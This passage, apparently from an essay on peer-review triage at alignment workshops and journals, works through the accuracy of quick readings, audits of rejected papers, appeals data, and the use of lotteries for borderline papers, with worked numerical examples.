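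A public rejection can lower *r* further. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that many machine-learning researchers worried that later reviewers would see the old rejection and mark the paper down. Some reported that they or a close collaborator had substantially changed a paper and still received word-for-word copies of its old public reviews. The Alignment Journal avoids this by keeping its desk rejections private.

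### A workshop with 600 hours

Suppose an alignment workshop receives 200 submissions and has 600 reviewer hours. A full review takes six hours, so without triage the workshop can fully review 100 papers. Suppose also that reviewers would accept 50 of the 200 if they could fully review them all. If the workshop chose 100 papers to review at random, it would find 25 of those 50 on average.

Instead, two people spend ten minutes each on every paper:

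- Quick readings: 200 × 2 × 10 minutes ≈ 67 hours
- Hours left: 600 − 67 = 533
- Full reviews: 533 ÷ 6 = 88, or 78 plus an audit sample of 10

The number of good papers the workshop finds depends on how well the quick readings predict full review. The table uses the bell-curve model from earlier sections. Accuracy is the correlation between the two readers' average score and the score from full review. For the last column, the workshop accepts any audited paper that passes.

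| Accuracy of quick readings | Good papers found with 88 reviews | Good papers lost | Error rate among rejects | Good papers found with 78 reviews and 10 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 22 | 28 | 25% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 23 | 20% | 27 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 18 | 16% | 31 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 12 | 11% | 37 |
| 0.77 | 44 | 6 | 6% | 42 |

In this model, the results of IJCAI's audit imply an accuracy of about 0.4. IJCAI used more readers per paper, so two readers would probably do a little worse unless they knew the subject unusually well. A whole NeurIPS committee would reach about 0.6. In the last row, a reader who sees quality perfectly still loses six papers because full review is noisy.

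Triage is worth doing here if its accuracy is above about 0.12. Below that, the workshop would find more good papers by skipping the quick readings and reviewing 100 randomly chosen papers. The audit loses the workshop at most one or two good papers. Some of the audited papers turn out to be good, and the workshop can accept them.

The average error rate understates the risk of rejecting a good paper at the cut. At an accuracy of 0.4, 16% of rejected papers are good, but a paper at the cut has a 25% chance of being good. If *r* is 0.5, stopping there makes sense only if a good paper is worth about 6 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5) = 48 reviewer hours. Organisers who value a good paper more than that should look for more reviewers. They could also use two reviewers per paper instead of three, which takes four hours per paper and allows 133 full reviews. A workshop can probably accept the noisier decisions,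 because authors it rejects can still publish elsewhere.

A venue should accept losing a few good papers. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulated conference, the AI gate worked best when it cut about one in twenty of the papers that deserved acceptance. A looser gate would have kept more of them but left reviewers less time to read each paper.

### What a small audit can show

Suppose a venue audits *n* randomly chosen rejects and full review accepts none of them. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of that result is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit:

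*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Audited rejects, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60 |
| 20 | 14% | 120 |
| 60 | 5% | 360 |

For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

If the workshop audits ten papers and none passes, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, about what rejecting papers at random would produce. If two of the ten pass, which is more likely, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. One year's audit at a small workshop can therefore reveal that triage is failing badly, but not that it is working.

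Six such audits make a much better sample. If 10 of 60 pass, the range narrows to about 8% to 29%. That still doesn't quite rule out random rejection, which would give 25% in this example. A venue can pool its own results over several years, as long as its editors and criteria stay roughly the same. Several venues can also share data, but they should report their results separately as well, since averaging a careful journal with a careless workshop could produce a figure that describes neither.

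Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. At six hours per paper, a sample that size would take over 14,000 hours to review, so alignment venues will have to accept rough estimates.

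Venues can still learn from one of the lawyers' mistakes. Lawyers often sample the unread pile, resume the search if they find anything relevant, and stop once a sample comes back clean. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites a detailed analysis of how this fails. If the sampling is repeated often enough, a sample will eventually come back clean by luck. If a venue's true error rate is 14%, a sample of 20 papers has only a 5% chance of containing no errors. But a venue that audits 20 papers every quarter has about a 40% chance of at least one such sample within ten quarters. A venue should fix the sample size in advance and publish every result.

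### Choosing the papers and hiding the audit

Mistakes are most common just below the cut, so it is tempting to take most of the audit sample from there. This is fine if the venue weights the results. Suppose the workshop rejects 122 papers, of which 40 were close to the cut. It audits 7 of those 40 and 3 of the other 82, and full review accepts two papers, both from the close group:

- Close to the cut: 2 ÷ 7 × 40 ≈ 11 good papers
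- Clear rejects: 0 ÷ 3 × 82 = 0 good papers
- Error rate among rejects: 11 ÷ 122 ≈ 9%

Without the weights, two out of ten would give an estimate of 20%. Each audited clear reject now represents 27 papers, so if a single one had passed, the estimate would have jumped to about 32%. A split of about four and six is better for estimating the overall error rate in this example, and it is close to what simple random sampling would give.

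Oversampling rejected papers near the cut is more useful for deciding whether to move it. A venue can compare these papers with papers of another kind that barely made the cut. If 20% of the audited philosophy rejects pass full review, but only 10% of the weakest mathematics papers that made the cut do, the venue should shift some reviewer hours to philosophy, assuming both kinds are equally valuable and take equally long to review. It should still audit some clear rejects, because a brilliant paper that the editor misunderstood would be among them.

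Reviewers shouldn't know which papers are part of the audit. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 133 junior reviewers, mostly students at leading American universities, each reviewed one of 19 papers. Those told that a similar venue had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 1.30. The trial included no senior reviewers, who may be less easily swayed, or may be just as biased but better at justifying their scores.

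A penalty that large could make an audit misleading. If papers' average scores at a venue have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, taking 0.78 points off each audited paper would reduce a pass rate of 17% to about 7%, and triage would appear to make less than half as many errors as it does.

To hide the audit, one person should keep the list of audited papers and mix them in with the others, using the same forms and deadlines. The final decision should go to a different editor from the one who rejected the paper, as IJCAI arranged, because the first editor has a reason to want it rejected again. At the Alignment Journal, the audited papers would also have to appear on the public list of papers under review, or their absence would reveal which ones they are. The authors needn't know either, as long as the venue tells everyone in advance that it runs random audits.

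### Why appeals are a poor check

Appeals look like a free audit, because authors point out the mistakes themselves. The best figures come from the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, which tells authors in its rejection letters that they can appeal. Stanbrook, Charlebois and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Outcomes of Appeals of Manuscripts Initially Rejected*, counted its appeals from 2007 to 2024, including appeals against rejections after peer review:

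| | Number | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected manuscripts | 13,419 | – |
| Appeals | 616 | 4.6% |
| Appeals granted | 214 | 34.7% |
| Published in the end | 58 | 27.1% |

The journal later published 0.4% of the manuscripts it had rejected, but 9.4% of those whose authors appealed. The true error rate could lie between these figures or outside them, because nobody knows how many of the other 12,803 papers should have been reconsidered.

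The outcome of an appeal also depended on things other than the paper. Authors based outside Canada had 0.38 times the odds of having an appeal granted. If a Canadian author had a 50% chance, a comparable foreign author would have had about 28%. The more generous of two randomly chosen editors typically had nearly double the odds of granting the same appeal. Appeals also succeeded more often when the rejection letter included a positive comment, which could mean that the paper was better or that the editor was already wavering.

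Appeals are still worth having, since they correct some mistakes and authors are entitled to a hearing. arXiv sends appeals to separate appellate moderators and resolves most within two weeks, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

### Alternatives to a flat rejection

A venue can reduce the harm of its mistakes without making fewer of them, by raising *r*.

Returning a paper for repair suits faults that an editor can point to, such as a missing lemma or an overstated abstract. If the workshop returns 40 papers and authors resubmit half, reading those 20 again takes about seven hours, little more than one full review. The editor should make clear that a repaired paper may still be rejected, because authors can easily take a list of faults as a promise of acceptance once they fix them. The editor shouldn't tell reviewers about the first submission, given what Stelmakh and colleagues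 found.

**Redirecting authors** takes even less time. Suppose a journal desk-rejects 150 papers, 15 of them good, and the editor spends five minutes on each rejection naming a more suitable venue, for a total of about 13 hours. If the advice raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.6, and a good paper is worth 100 hours, it saves 15 × 0.1 × 100 = 150 hours of value. Newcomers probably benefit most, since the authors who do badly after a rejection seem to be those who don't know where to go next. But the editor has to know the other venues well enough to avoid sending people to a second rejection.

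The Alignment Forum in effect **publishes without endorsement** by leaving posts on LessWrong. A workshop could similarly list all its submissions online and give talks only to the accepted ones. Readers could then find papers that the organisers underrated, though few may look. The list should label the other papers "not reviewed" rather than "rejected", partly because that is true of most of them and partly so that later reviewers aren't prejudiced against them. Authors should be able to opt out. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* suggests that public records discourage people from submitting weaker papers. That would help a crowded workshop, but a public list might also deter some good authors.

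### Drawing lots for borderline papers

When two papers are too close to call, a venue can draw lots. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, has done this since 2019 for a few proposals near its funding cutoff. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe a method for choosing which proposals go into the draw:

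1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model corrects for harsh and generous members, then estimates the chance that each proposal is better than each of the others.
3. These chances give every proposal an expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each other proposal is better. If B has a 30% chance of being better than A, and C has a 20% chance, A's expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.
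4. The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
5. The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose ranges cross the line go into the lottery.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on the scores from five fellowship panels in 2020. Three panels needed no lottery, and in each of the other two, four proposals would have competed for two places. A range with a 95% chance of containing the true rank, instead of 50%, would have put many more proposals into the draw. The researchers call the choice of 50% a political one, made to keep the lottery small.

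The real lotteries have been small too. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that in the August 2019 fellowship round, 8 of 134 applications went into the draw and 4 won. It also compared the official decisions with those of a simpler procedure that used three reviewers' scores and no meeting. The two agreed on 97% of the applications that the SNSF had funded or rejected without discussion, but on only 64% of the middle group, where chance would give about 50%. The procedures shared two reviewers, so fully independent ones would probably have agreed less. These results support using a lottery only for the middle group.

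SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* says that, since 2021, lots may be drawn when the funding line runs through a group of equally good proposals. The SNSF puts numbered slips into opaque capsules, draws them from a transparent bowl and films the draw. It tells applicants by letter when lots decided the outcome, so those who lose learn that their proposals were good. The SNSF's Marco Bieri said in an interview with Trentacosti (2021), *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, that no applicant had objected to the lottery as such during the trial, though it led to some discussion among the panellists. None of this shows that the lottery picks better research.

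Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if the funder's statistical model is right, some fixed choice always does at least as well as a lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average over the selections it might produce, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. The case for a lottery therefore has to rest on its other advantages. It saves time spent arguing over ties, removes the chance to favour a friend, and offers some protection if the model is wrong.

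Goldberg and colleagues also found that funding more grants can lower a proposal's chances under the SNSF's method. When they reran it on real data from 2020, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. Their own method, MERIT, gives proposals different chances in order to select as many of the best as possible in the worst case, but it can have the same problem.

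A conference would need a much larger lottery than the SNSF does. In the Swiss data, where nine panel members scored nearly every proposal, 3.7% of proposals went into the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the same rule to ICLR 2025, where each paper had only a few reviews, 23% to 28% of submissions did. An alignment venue also has few reviews per paper, so it should probably limit the lottery to a fixed number of places.

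Wider lotteries may also attract more applicants. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, awards its small grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality threshold. About 60% pass. After the lottery began, applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to over 1,100 a round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy was pleased because award holders also became more diverse. A similar rise would bring the invented workshop 340 submissions, and its quick readings would take 113 hours in total instead of 67.

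A German funder put the lottery before peer review instead. This can reduce costs and raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). If the workshop held a lottery first, it would fully review 100 random papers and find 25 good ones, compared with 32 if it selected papers through quick readings with an accuracy of 0.4. An organiser who suspected the quick readers of serious bias might accept that substantial loss.

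A small lottery at the cut would also serve as an audit. Suppose the workshop sends its 70 best-scoring papers to full review and fills the remaining 18 places by lottery from the next 36. At an accuracy of 0.4, it would lose on average less than a third of one good paper compared with taking the top 88, but it would get full reviews of 18 randomly chosen borderline papers every year without adding any review hours.
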